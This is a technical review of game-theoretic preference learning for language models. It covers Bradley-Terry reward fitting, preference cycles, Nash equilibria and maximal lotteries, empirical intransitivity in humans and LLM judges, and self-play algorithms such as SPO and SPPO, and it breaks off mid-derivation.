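# Game-theoretic preference learning and the Nash equilibria of language-model self-play

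## Preference games and their equilibria

Game-theoretic preference learning is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons between pairs of responses. Two language models answer the same prompt, and the one whose answer a judge prefers wins the round. Training aims at a Nash equilibrium, where neither model could do better by changing how it answers while the other keeps answering the same way. Usually one model plays both sides, which researchers call self-play. The methods are a variation on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of making a language model helpful once it has learned to predict text. Unlike RLHF, they don't assign a numerical score to every response.

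### Learning a score from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Somebody has to specify the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. People can usually tell which of two answers they like better, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) traces the method to two groups that independently proposed learning from relative judgments in 2011. The name RLHF appeared roughly ten years later.

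In this literature a language model is a policy: a rule π that gives every possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). RLHF starts from a fixed reference policy μ, typically a pretrained model that has also learned to imitate some good answers. Annotators read a prompt and two responses and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, then learns a score r(x, y) for each response that accounts for those choices. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

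P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers y to y' (the formula omits the prompt because it is the same for both). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when y's score is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all recorded pairs.

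In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π, μ)

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty of strength τ on the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / μ(y | x)) over those responses. The divergence is zero when π equals μ and grows as the two move apart. The penalty keeps the policy near text similar to what the reward model was trained on. If π could be any distribution, the maximizer would be π(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this can amplify small errors, because a slight difference in score shifts a lot of probability when the penalty is weak. With τ = 0.02, a score lead of 0.1 over another response multiplies a response's relative odds by e^5, or about 148.

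### What one score per response leaves out

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with three people and three colours. Ana ranks red over blue over green, Bob ranks green over red over blue, and Carla ranks blue over green over red. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. To represent these majorities, a reward function would need r(red) > r(blue) > r(green) > r(red), which no numbers can satisfy. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this impossibility as their main reason for abandoning the reward model. How often real preferences form such cycles is a separate, empirical question.

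The Bradley-Terry formula assumes more than a consistent ranking. If y beats y' 73% of the time and y' beats y'' 73% of the time, then y must beat y'' 88% of the time, because the log-odds add. Human preferences need not follow this rule.

A reward model trained on such people still produces scores. A theorem shows that, with unlimited comparisons and a free choice of score for each response, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda score, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is the probability that it beats a response drawn at random from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. This ranking can overrule a majority even when there is no cycle. In another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. A majority puts blue first, but red wins the Borda count by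 7 to 6, with 2 for green, so a reward maximizer answers red. If green is removed, blue wins. I would not call the Borda answer absurd, because red is nobody's last choice and, as Halpern and colleagues note, the rule favours broad acceptability over narrower majorities. But practitioners who fit a reward model this way are choosing this voting rule, probably without meaning to.

The Borda score also depends on which responses are in the comparison data. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that whenever a Bradley-Terry model cannot match the true preferences exactly, its fitted scores depend on the policy that generated the training pairs. They propose learning the pairwise preferences directly, with a model that takes both responses as input. Its ideal output, the share of people who prefer y to y', does not depend on how the pairs were generated,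 though a model trained on limited data will still be more accurate on some pairs than on others.

### The preference game

The preference function P(y ≻ y') is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y' for a given prompt. It only has to satisfy P(y ≻ y') = 1 − P(y' ≻ y), so the probability is 1/2 when a response is compared with itself. The preference oracle supplies the comparisons in training, and can be people, a trained preference model, or a language model prompted to judge. Averaging P(y ≻ y') over prompts and over the responses that two policies π and π' produce gives P(π ≻ π'), the probability that π produces the preferred response.

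In the preference game, one player submits π and receives P(π ≻ π'), while the other submits π' and receives the remainder, 1 − P(π ≻ π'). The payoffs always sum to one, so a gain for either player is a loss for the other. The aim is a policy that solves

max over π, min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

For each candidate π, the inner minimum selects the rival that does best against it. The outer maximum then selects the candidate with the best worst case. A solution is called a Nash policy.

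Such a policy always exists when the set of responses is finite. Because P(π ≻ π') is linear in each player's probabilities, von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem applies, so the highest win probability the first player can guarantee equals the lowest cap the second player can impose on it. Let v be this common value. The game is symmetric, so the second player can also guarantee at most v, which makes the lowest cap on the first player 1 − v. Hence v = 1 − v, and v is one half. A Nash policy π* therefore wins at least half the time against any rival. If both players adopt it, each wins with probability one half and neither can do better by deviating, so the pair (π*, π*) is an equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues use this symmetry to justify training a single model against itself instead of training two separate opponents.

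Some preference games have an equilibrium only if policies can be random. In the colour example, each colour loses to another by two votes to one, but a policy that names each colour a third of the time ties with every other policy. Language models already sample their responses, so they can follow such a policy. When one response beats every other, as blue does in the five-person example, the unique Nash policy always gives that response. If the preferences come from a true reward function, and there is no penalty or other constraint, the Nash policy maximizes that reward.

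Maximizing a score and maximizing the chance of winning can lead to different policies, even when the score is correct, if the choice of policy is restricted. Munos and colleagues construct an example with three responses whose preferences fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, with scores 0, log 9 and log 2. They allow only policies that give the first response exactly twice the probability of the second. The highest average score, about 0.73, comes from mixing the first two responses, while always giving the third scores about 0.69. Yet the third response beats that mixture with probability 50/99. This margin is tiny, so the example doesn't show how much the difference matters in practice.

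Exploitability measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is one half minus the policy's win probability against its best opponent:

exploitability(π) = 1/2 − min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

A Nash policy has zero exploitability. Because payoffs are linear, there is always a best opponent that gives a single fixed response to each prompt, so in a small game one can find it by checking the responses one at a time. Many papers instead report the duality gap, the sum of both players' shortfalls, which is twice the exploitability when the players use the same policy.

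The idea is much older than language models. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, credit it to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and to Peter Fishburn, who developed it independently in 1984 as a voting rule called maximal lotteries. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered it. In the voting version, the payoff is the majority margin, the share of voters who prefer one option minus the share who prefer the other, and the election result is a lottery over candidates. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) brought the idea to machine learning in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. Their typical example was a search engine that shows a user results from two rankings and observes which the user favours. They called the solution a von Neumann winner and treated whole policies as the players' moves, which applying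 the game to language models later required. Munos and colleagues made that application in a paper that first appeared in December 2023, and called their approach Nash learning from human feedback. At about the same time, Swamy and colleagues used the name minimax winner for the same solution that earlier work had called a maximal lottery or a von Neumann winner.

### Three types of annotator

An example from Munos and colleagues shows how the reward maximizer and the Nash policy can differ. There are three responses and three types of annotator. Each type has a fixed preference on one pair of responses and chooses either response with equal probability on the other two pairs. Type 1 always prefers y2 to y1, type 2 always prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 always prefers y3 to y2. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each.

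When ε = 0.1, type 1 is somewhat rarer. The probability that y2 beats y1 is one half plus half of type 1's share, or 0.617. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.692 both for y1 beating y3 and for y3 beating y2, so the preferences form a cycle.

If the training data contain all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives scores of about 0.1 for y1, 0 for y3 and −0.1 for y2, so a pure reward maximizer always answers y1. The fitted model gets the direction of the comparison between y1 and y2 wrong, predicting that y1 wins with probability 0.55 when the true probability is 0.383. An opponent that always answers y2 therefore beats the reward maximizer 61.7% of the time, which gives the maximizer an exploitability of 0.117.

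The Nash policy gives the three responses weights of about (0.383, 0.383, 0.233). In a cycle of three, each response's weight is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Suppose y1 beats y2 with probability 1/2 + a, y2 beats y3 with probability 1/2 + b, and y3 beats y1 with probability 1/2 + c, and let p1, p2 and p3 be the weights. The mixture ties with y1 only if its losses through y2 equal its gains through y3, so a·p2 = c·p3. It ties with y2 only if a·p1 = b·p3. Together these give p1 : p2 : p3 = b : c : a, and the mixture then ties with y3 as well.

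The example's cycle runs in the opposite direction, but the same rule applies. Before normalization, y1 gets 0.192, the margin between y2 and y3; y2 gets 0.192, the margin between y1 and y3; and y3 gets 0.117, the margin between y1 and y2. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives the weights above. Oddly, if y1 beat y3 by a larger margin, y2 would gain weight.

The two solutions also react differently to small changes in the population. When ε drops from just above zero to just below it, the reward maximizer switches from always answering y1 to always answering y2. The Nash weights barely change, from (0.338, 0.338, 0.323) at ε = 0.01 to (0.328, 0.328, 0.343) at ε = −0.01. Munos and colleagues take this as evidence that the equilibrium better reflects the diversity of the annotators. I find the stability argument persuasive for this game, but it compares the equilibrium with a reward maximizer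 that has no KL penalty. With a penalty of τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability, the reward maximizer at ε = 0.1 gives y1 about two thirds of the weight rather than all of it. The equilibrium also depends on the make-up of the population. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) illustrates how a modest shift in the mix of voter groups can change the lottery even when every majority keeps its direction, as expected when the lottery depends on the size of each margin.

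### The regularized game

Language-model training nearly always keeps a KL penalty, and the game has a version with one. Each player pays for its own distance from the reference policy:

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π', μ)

Munos and colleagues include the penalty because the preference model is likely to be most accurate on responses like those in its training data, and because a developer may want to stay close to a policy already known to be safe.

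The payoffs of this regularized game still sum to one, and its equilibrium is unique, whereas the original game may have several. The KL term makes each player's payoff strictly concave in that player's own policy, so each opponent has exactly one best reply. If there were two equilibria, pairing one player's policy from the first with the other player's policy from the second would also give an equilibrium, because the game is constant-sum. Both equilibrium policies would then be best replies to the same opponent, so they would be identical.

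The equilibrium also has a revealing form. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, state it in terms of logits, the logarithms of the probabilities up to a constant. Written out for the probabilities themselves, it is

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ)

This is the RLHF solution with the score r(y) replaced by the probability that y beats the equilibrium policy. The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so one cannot compute it directly from the right-hand side, and the training algorithms are designed to find it. Economists call this kind of solution a quantal response equilibrium.

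A large τ keeps the equilibrium close to μ, and a small τ lets it approach an equilibrium of the original game. At intermediate values, it matches neither exactly. With the three types of annotator, ε = 0.1, a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the regularized equilibrium is about (0.403, 0.313, 0.284). In the original game, always answering y1 beats this mixture with probability 0.518, so the mixture's exploitability in that game is 0.018. A theorem that an algorithm reaches "the Nash equilibrium" may refer to either game, so it is worth checking which one.

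Differences in notation can also mislead. Here, τ is the strength of regularization and η is the step size, which sets how strongly one update moves the policy. Horwitz and colleagues write β for τ, whereas Halpern and colleagues write the RLHF penalty with 1/β and use η for something unrelated. Dudík and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues score a duel from −1 to 1, so the value of their game is zero instead of one half, and a shortfall of 0.1 on their scale is 0.05 in probability.

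### The average and the last iterate

Training produces a sequence of policies π_1, π_2, …, π_T, which mathematicians call iterates. A basic self-play rule is the multiplicative weights update, also known as Hedge:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

Responses that beat the current policy gain probability and the others lose it. When preferences form a cycle, these shifts can continue forever. In the example with three types of annotator, suppose the policy favours y1. Then y2 does well against it and gains probability, which helps y3, and as y3 gains probability, y1 does well again. *On incremental deployability* (2018) contains a proof that in rock-paper-scissors, the simplest such game, the policies Hedge produces move away from the equilibrium. Their average still converges to it because deviations in different directions cancel out.

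An algorithm might return either the average iterate, which is the mixture (π_1 + … + π_T)/T of all the policies from training, or the last iterate, which is the final policy π_T. Guarantees for the average iterate are the classical kind and are easier to prove. The main theorem of Swamy and colleagues is of this type.

The average is awkward for a laboratory that releases one model, because using it exactly means storing every version of a network with billions of parameters and picking one at random for each response. Averaging the parameters takes little compute, but it does not generally average the response probabilities. Munos and colleagues try a variant of this and describe it as a first-order approximation. They designed their main algorithm, Nash-MD, so that the last iterate itself converges to the equilibrium of the regularized game. Without such a guarantee, the model users get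 depends on when training stopped. In the game with three types of annotator, a run that ends while nearly all the weight is on y1 produces a model that loses to y2 about 62% of the time, however good the average over the run was.

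## How often preferences form cycles, and what the equilibrium does with them

Swamy and colleagues dropped the reward model because no set of scores can represent a preference cycle. How much this matters in practice depends on how often cycles occur, which differs for individual people, majorities, and language models acting as judges.

### Individual people

The classic experiment is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered people pairs of gambles from a series in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Neighbouring gambles had such similar odds that a person might ignore the odds and take the larger prize, but choose the better odds when comparing the two ends of the series, which would make a cycle. Tversky screened 18 students, kept eight whose early choices suggested this pattern, and showed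 them each pair 20 times. He concluded that most of the eight had cyclic preferences.

People who face the same choice 20 times don't always answer the same way, so some apparent cycles are noise. Iverson and Falmagne (1985), in *Statistical Issues in Measurement*, corrected Tversky's significance test and found a clear violation of transitivity in only one of the eight people. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reanalyzed his data and more than 20 other studies. They pointed out that someone whose ranking is always consistent, but changes between choices, can produce choice frequencies that look cyclic. Many of the data sets fit that description. The evidence for cycles within one person is therefore weak. Tversky's experiment also could not give a base rate, because he picked both the gambles and the people to produce cycles.

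### Majorities

A majority can cycle even if every voter is consistent, as in the three-colour example. Kenneth May's *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954) is often cited for this. In the study, 62 students chose between three hypothetical marriage partners, one very intelligent, one very good-looking and one rich. The intelligent candidate beat the good-looking one by 39 votes to 23, the good-looking one beat the rich one by 57 to 5, and the rich one beat the intelligent one by 33 to 29. But 17 students had cyclic preferences themselves, all in the same direction as the majority. Without them the cycle disappears, because the good-looking candidate beats the intelligent one by 23 to 22 and the rich one by 40 to 5.

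Elections give a better idea of how often cycles occur. Adrian Van Deemen (2014), in *On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox*, gathered studies of 265 elections and found a majority cycle in 25 of them, about 9%. That share is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election with a cycle.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that cycles are almost unavoidable because a prompt has far more possible answers than an election has candidates. In their model, m people each rank n responses. Each person picks a top response with probability proportional to a positive weight λ, then repeatedly picks the next from those that remain in the same way. People choose independently, and the weights stay within fixed bounds. With three or more people, the probability of a majority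 cycle is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on n.

The case of three people with equal weights shows where the exponential comes from. Three people can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these make a cycle, so any given triple cycles with probability 1/18. The n responses can be split into n/3 separate triples, which cycle independently, so the chance that none of them cycles is (17/18)^(n/3). The chance of a cycle somewhere is therefore at least 43% with 30 responses and above 99% with 300. But the expected share of cyclic triples is 1/18 for any number of responses.

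A bigger problem with reading this as a result about human preferences is that the cycles come from taking the majority of a small panel. In the model, a randomly drawn person ranks y above y' with probability λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(y')). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with score log λ, so a reward model fits the population's preferences perfectly. If one response has twice the weight λ of another, two thirds of the population prefer it, but a panel of three will favour the other one 26% of the time. For a fixed set of responses with unequal weights, the cycles disappear as the panel grows. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust majorities of three annotators, but it is not evidence that the population's own preferences cycle.

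### Language-model judges

Many training runs take their comparisons from a language model, which can be inconsistent in ways people are not. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would make 25% of triples cyclic, which is a useful baseline.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge. They emphasize that a third to two thirds of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion, but eight summaries make 56 triples, so a single cycle is under 2% of them. They queried each pair three times, and three queries cannot be split evenly between the two orders of presentation, so some of the cycles could reflect a bias toward whichever summary came first.

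Position bias in LLM judges can be strong. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used two OpenAI models as judges, both now long superseded, and averaged each verdict over both orders of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo was intransitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models being compared differed widely in ability, and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo was intransitive on 21% to 23%, hardly better than coin tosses, and position affected at least one of its verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. Position bias didn't explain all the intransitivity, because GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes intransitive even where order made no difference. But when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycle among 20 models.

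Controlling more strictly for presentation order removes nearly all the cycles. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, asked four judges to choose between summaries of 200 news articles, and 24% to 53% of the choices flipped when the order of the summaries changed. Among triples whose three verdicts all stayed the same in both orders, at most 1.7% were cyclic. Some of these samples were small, and with no cycles in 117 triples, the true rate could still be about 2.5%. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, treated a flipped verdict as a tie and found a cycle rate of 0.0% for all six judges on two collections of school texts.

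Brocai and Becker did find that, in 4% to 29% of triples, a judge could not separate A from B or B from C but had a preference between A and C. This is reasonable, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. It also explains some high inconsistency rates. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, report a rate of 15.22% for Llama-3.1-70B, but they count these tie patterns as violations, and they count a whole set of four or five responses as inconsistent if it contains a single violation. When they used the model's probabilities to break the ties, the rate fell to 4.40%.

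The near-zero rates may still understate how often cycles occur in self-play. Filtering out flipped verdicts mostly removes pairs of similar quality, where Xu and colleagues found the most intransitivity. Self-play compares samples from the same model or closely related ones, so many of its pairs will be similar in quality. A low cycle rate also doesn't show that a judge is good. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that invents a random ranking on each run and answers every comparison accordingly, so it never produces a cycle even though its rankings are worthless. In the paper's tests on housing and emergency-room priorities, Llama had the fewest cycles, while Qwen gave the most stable rankings from run to run.

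### Preference models that can represent cycles

A network that reads both responses together can learn any pattern of preferences, but comparing K responses with one another takes a number of evaluations that grows with K². The general preference model is cheaper. As Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, the model turns each response into a vector v(y) of even length 2d and computes

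P(y ≻ y') = σ(v(y)ᵀ W v(y'))

The matrix W is skew-symmetric, so swapping the two responses flips the sign of the result. The network processes each response only once.

With d = 1, one can picture every response as a point on a circle, and the number inside σ as the sine of the angle by which y is ahead of y'. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.70. No fourth response can beat all three, because it would have to be less than 180 degrees ahead of each, and they are spread around the whole circle. Huang and colleagues prove that a response can beat everything in a cycle only if d > 1, and that however large d is, there is some cycle for which no such response exists.

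Their remedy is to add an ordinary score:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y') + v(y)ᵀ W v(y'))

By an earlier theorem, any such game splits uniquely into a transitive part and a cyclic part. A response's score in the transitive part is its average log-odds against all responses, and the cyclic part averages to zero. On the circle, the cyclic term never exceeds 1, so a response whose score is more than 1 higher beats all three. In the game with three types of annotator, the transitive scores are close to those of the Bradley-Terry fit, and the cyclic part adds log-odds of 0.70 around the ring.

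The gain in accuracy on real data is small. Huang and colleagues report an improvement of 1.23% with the small model Gemma-2B-it on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests whether a model ranks one good answer above three worse ones. Such questions contain no cycles, so the gain is unlikely to come from representing cycles. The model's extra flexibility may have helped in some other way. The split model also beat the general preference model on synthetic data that the experimenters had built to contain cycles.

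### Winners, false cycles and near-copies

A Nash policy is a maximal lottery, so results from voting theory apply to it. If there is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to every other response, the Nash policy always gives it, because any policy that sometimes gives another response loses to the Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no exact ties, an equilibrium consists of a single response only when there is a Condorcet winner. If always giving y is an equilibrium, no response beats y, and without ties y must beat all the others.

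Many cycles therefore have no effect on the equilibrium. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with probabilities 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, and the Nash policy always gives the fourth. In general, the equilibrium uses only responses from the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it, though it may not use the whole group. In another example, four responses form one large cycle, but the equilibrium gives three of them with probability 1/3 each and never gives the fourth. The percentage of cyclic triples is weak evidence of whether the best responses to a prompt form a cycle.

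A judge's errors can create a false cycle among the top answers. When those answers are nearly tied, the cycle changes what the model says much more than how often people prefer it. Suppose A truly beats B with probability 0.52, B beats C with 0.52, and A beats C with 0.53, so that the Nash policy always answers A. If the judge estimates the last probability as 0.49, the equilibrium becomes 40% A, 20% B and 40% C. Under the true probabilities, A beats this mixture only 51.6% of the time, so the mixture's exploitability is 0.016.

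Larger errors on rare responses are harder to control. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) sample responses from the reference policy and solve the game among them with an imperfect oracle. They bound the duality gap by 3εC and show that no method can do much better in the worst case. Here ε is the oracle's root-mean-square error on pairs from the reference policy, and C measures how far any policy can depart from the reference. For a finite set of responses, C is one divided by the probability of the rarest response. If a response has a probability of one in a million, C is at least a million, and the bound is useful only if the oracle is almost perfect.

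Adding a near-copy of an option need not change the equilibrium. In the five-person example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, every voter ranks green directly behind red, so green is a slightly worse copy of red. Including green changes the Borda winner but not the Nash policy. Brandl and colleagues prove more generally that when voters rank a group of similar options next to one another, the group's total probability under a maximal lottery is what a single representative would get. Also, a lottery that is maximal for each of two separate electorates is maximal for the two combined. Under some technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only random voting rule with both properties, and no deterministic rule has both.

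The KL penalty weakens this protection. In the regularized game, exact copies share their probability in proportion to their probabilities under the reference policy. If the reference policy splits a fixed probability among ten phrasings of an answer, the answer's total probability at equilibrium doesn't change, but if having ten phrasings makes the reference policy more likely to give the answer at all, its equilibrium probability rises too.

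### Average satisfaction and minority views

A policy that beats every rival at least half the time can still leave people poorly satisfied on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this gap in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their model, each user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for each response, and prefers y to y' with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y'))), where β sets how reliably choices follow utilities. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. For large β, the Nash policy's distortion is about β/2, and no method that learns from such comparisons can guarantee less. Standard RLHF has a distortion of at least about β without a KL constraint. With one, its distortion can grow exponentially in β or even be unbounded, depending on how developers sample the pairs of responses.

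A small example shows why even the best method can lose utility. Suppose β = 10 and one user in four values y at 1 and y' at 0, while the other three value y at 0 and y' at 0.1. Average utility is 0.25 for y and 0.075 for y'. But y' wins 55% of comparisons, because the users who mildly prefer it outnumber the one who strongly prefers y. The Nash policy therefore always chooses y' and gets less than a third of the achievable average utility. A reward maximizer without a penalty would make the same choice, so the advantage of the Nash policy lies in worst cases with more responses or badly sampled pairs.

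The equilibrium also doesn't reproduce the spread of opinion. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the Nash policy answers A every time. In a three-way cycle with equal majorities, it gives each answer one third of the time, whether those majorities are 51% or 99%. Changing the payoff doesn't solve this. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that no smooth payoff computed from pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a target distribution, even when preferences fit Bradley-Terry.

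A serious objection to the claim that Nash training protects diversity is that, where a Condorcet winner exists, it excludes minority preferences as completely as reward maximization does. Liu and colleagues accept that both methods then collapse to one response, but reply that the Nash policy at least collapses to one that a majority prefers to each alternative. That is a fair defence of the choice of response, but it doesn't address the exclusion of minority preferences.

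They also argue that Condorcet winners are rare. In their model, the probability of one falls roughly as n^(−1/2) with three labelers, and almost as fast as 1/n with a large odd number of them. This result relies on the same small panels as their result on cycles. In the full population behind the model, the response with the highest weight is a Condorcet winner unless it ties for first.

In practice, the KL penalty does more to preserve minority answers. With the 60/40 split and a reference policy that assigns A and B equal probability, the regularized equilibrium at τ = 0.1 produces A 73% of the time, while RLHF with a correct Bradley-Terry score produces it 98% of the time. This comparison overstates the game's advantage, because win probabilities and scores are on different scales and the same τ is a weaker penalty for RLHF. At τ = 1, RLHF produces A exactly 60% of the time.

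Another option is to compute a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a type of task or a group of users, as Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) do when choosing among AI systems in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*. A view that loses overall can then win within the group that holds it. For a language model, this would require knowing which group a user belongs to, and minorities within each group would still face the same problem.

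## Theorems about the average of all policies in training

A linear program can find the Nash policy exactly when a game has only a few responses. A language model has too many possible responses for that, so training has to approach the equilibrium step by step, using comparisons between sampled responses. The oldest guarantees for such procedures are about the average of all the policies produced during training.

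### One learner instead of two

The classical approach trains two players against each other using algorithms that keep each player's regret low. A player's regret after T rounds is the amount by which the best fixed policy, chosen in hindsight, would have outscored the policies the player used. Under a no-regret algorithm, this total grows more slowly than T, so the regret per round goes to zero whatever the opponent does. When both players of a constant-sum game use such algorithms, their average policies converge to an equilibrium.

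For language models, this would mean holding two large networks in memory and training each while the other changes, which is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one network is enough. They call their method Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO).

The proof is by induction. Suppose two copies of the same deterministic algorithm start from the same policy π_1. In each round, each player learns how well every response would have done against the other player's policy. If both players use π_t, the first player's payoff for a response y is P(y ≻ π_t). The second player's payoff for y is 1 − P(π_t ≻ y), which is the same number. Since their algorithms and histories are identical, both players choose the same policy for round t + 1. They therefore use the same policy in every round, so the second copy is redundant. Swamy and colleagues extend the argument to randomized algorithms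 and to learners that see only single comparisons.

The guarantee for the average policy π̄ = (π_1 + … + π_T)/T takes two more lines. A policy ties with itself, so the learner earns exactly 1/2 per round, and its regret is

Reg(T) = max over π of Σ P(π ≻ π_t) − T/2

Because P is linear in the opponent's probabilities, the sum equals T · P(π ≻ π̄). Dividing by T gives

max over π of P(π ≻ π̄) − 1/2 = Reg(T)/T

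The left side is the exploitability of π̄, which therefore equals the learner's regret per round. Swamy and colleagues state the theorem for the duality gap, which is twice the exploitability, or 2Reg(T)/T.

### The multiplicative weights update

One way to get low regret is to maximize, in each round, the chance of beating the current policy minus a penalty for moving away from it:

P(π ≻ π_t) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t)

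This is the RLHF objective with P(y ≻ π_t) as the score, the current policy as the reference and τ = 1/η. Its maximizer therefore has the familiar exponential form:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t

This is the same multiplicative weights update with its normalizer, Z_t, written out. Z_t is the average of exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) over responses y drawn from π_t.

Taking logarithms and averaging over the responses of any fixed policy π gives an identity that settles most questions about this update:

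KL(π, π_t) − KL(π, π_{t+1}) = η P(π ≻ π_t) − log Z_t

The left side is how much closer to π the update moves the policy. The average of P(y ≻ π_t) over π_t's responses is 1/2, so Jensen's inequality gives log Z_t ≥ η/2. Since win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma gives log Z_t ≤ η/2 + η²/8.

The upper bound yields the guarantee for the average. Adding up the identity over T rounds and rearranging,

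P(π ≻ π̄) ≤ 1/2 + KL(π, π_1)/(ηT) + η/8

With a fixed step size η, the last term does not vanish as T grows, so longer runs need a smaller η. For policies π with KL(π, π_1) at most K, the best choice is η = √(8K/T), and no such policy beats the average by more than √(K/(2T)).

This is slow for a language model. If a rival always gives the same 100-token answer, and the starting model gives each token a probability of about 37%, then K is 100, and the bound takes 20,000 updates to limit this rival's win rate against the average to 55%. Published training runs use a handful of iterations. After three iterations, the bound is informative only for rivals with K below 1.5, such as one that always gives an answer the starting model gave at least 22% of the time.

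### SPPO's squared loss

A neural network stores parameters rather than a table of response probabilities, so the update cannot multiply each response's probability directly. Training must instead minimize a loss whose minimizer is the updated policy.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, propose SPPO, whose full name is confusingly the same as SPO's. They start from the logarithm of the update:

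log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t

In each iteration, the current model writes K responses to every prompt, the preference oracle compares them with one another, and each response's share of wins estimates P(y ≻ π_t). The new model then minimizes the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. Estimating log Z_t would take further samples, so Wu and colleagues replace it with η/2. The loss becomes the average over sampled responses of

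[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)]²

Their theorem shows that the average policy has a duality gap of O(1/√T) when η is proportional to 1/√T. It assumes realizability, meaning that in every iteration some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the updated policy exactly, and training finds it. The theorem applies to the loss with the true normalizer, whereas the experiments use η/2 in its place.

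Replacing log Z_t with η/2 is exact only if every response ties with π_t, because only then does Jensen's inequality hold with equality, and in that case the update changes nothing. The error is at most η²/8, which is negligible for small steps. But Wu and colleagues use η of about 1,000 in their experiments, and they calculate that log Z_t is close to η, not η/2, if the oracle ranks all responses in a strict order. With η = 1,000, log Z_t would be about 993. For a response that wins 60% of its comparisons, the exact update would then divide its probability by e^393, while the target in the simplified loss multiplies it by e^100.

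Neither target is attainable in practice, and a short training run presumably moves only a little towards either. Wu and colleagues defend the constant as a baseline that reduces noise and need not be exact. That reasonably justifies the training recipe, but the theorem's bound is useless at η = 1,000, because the term η/8 alone is 125.

### DNO's regression and its contrastive shortcut

Comparing two responses removes the normalizer altogether. Subtracting the logarithmic update for y₂ from the one for y₁ cancels log Z_t and leaves a condition on differences:

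(1/η) [log(π(y₁)/π_t(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_t(y₂))] = P(y₁ ≻ π_t) − P(y₂ ≻ π_t)

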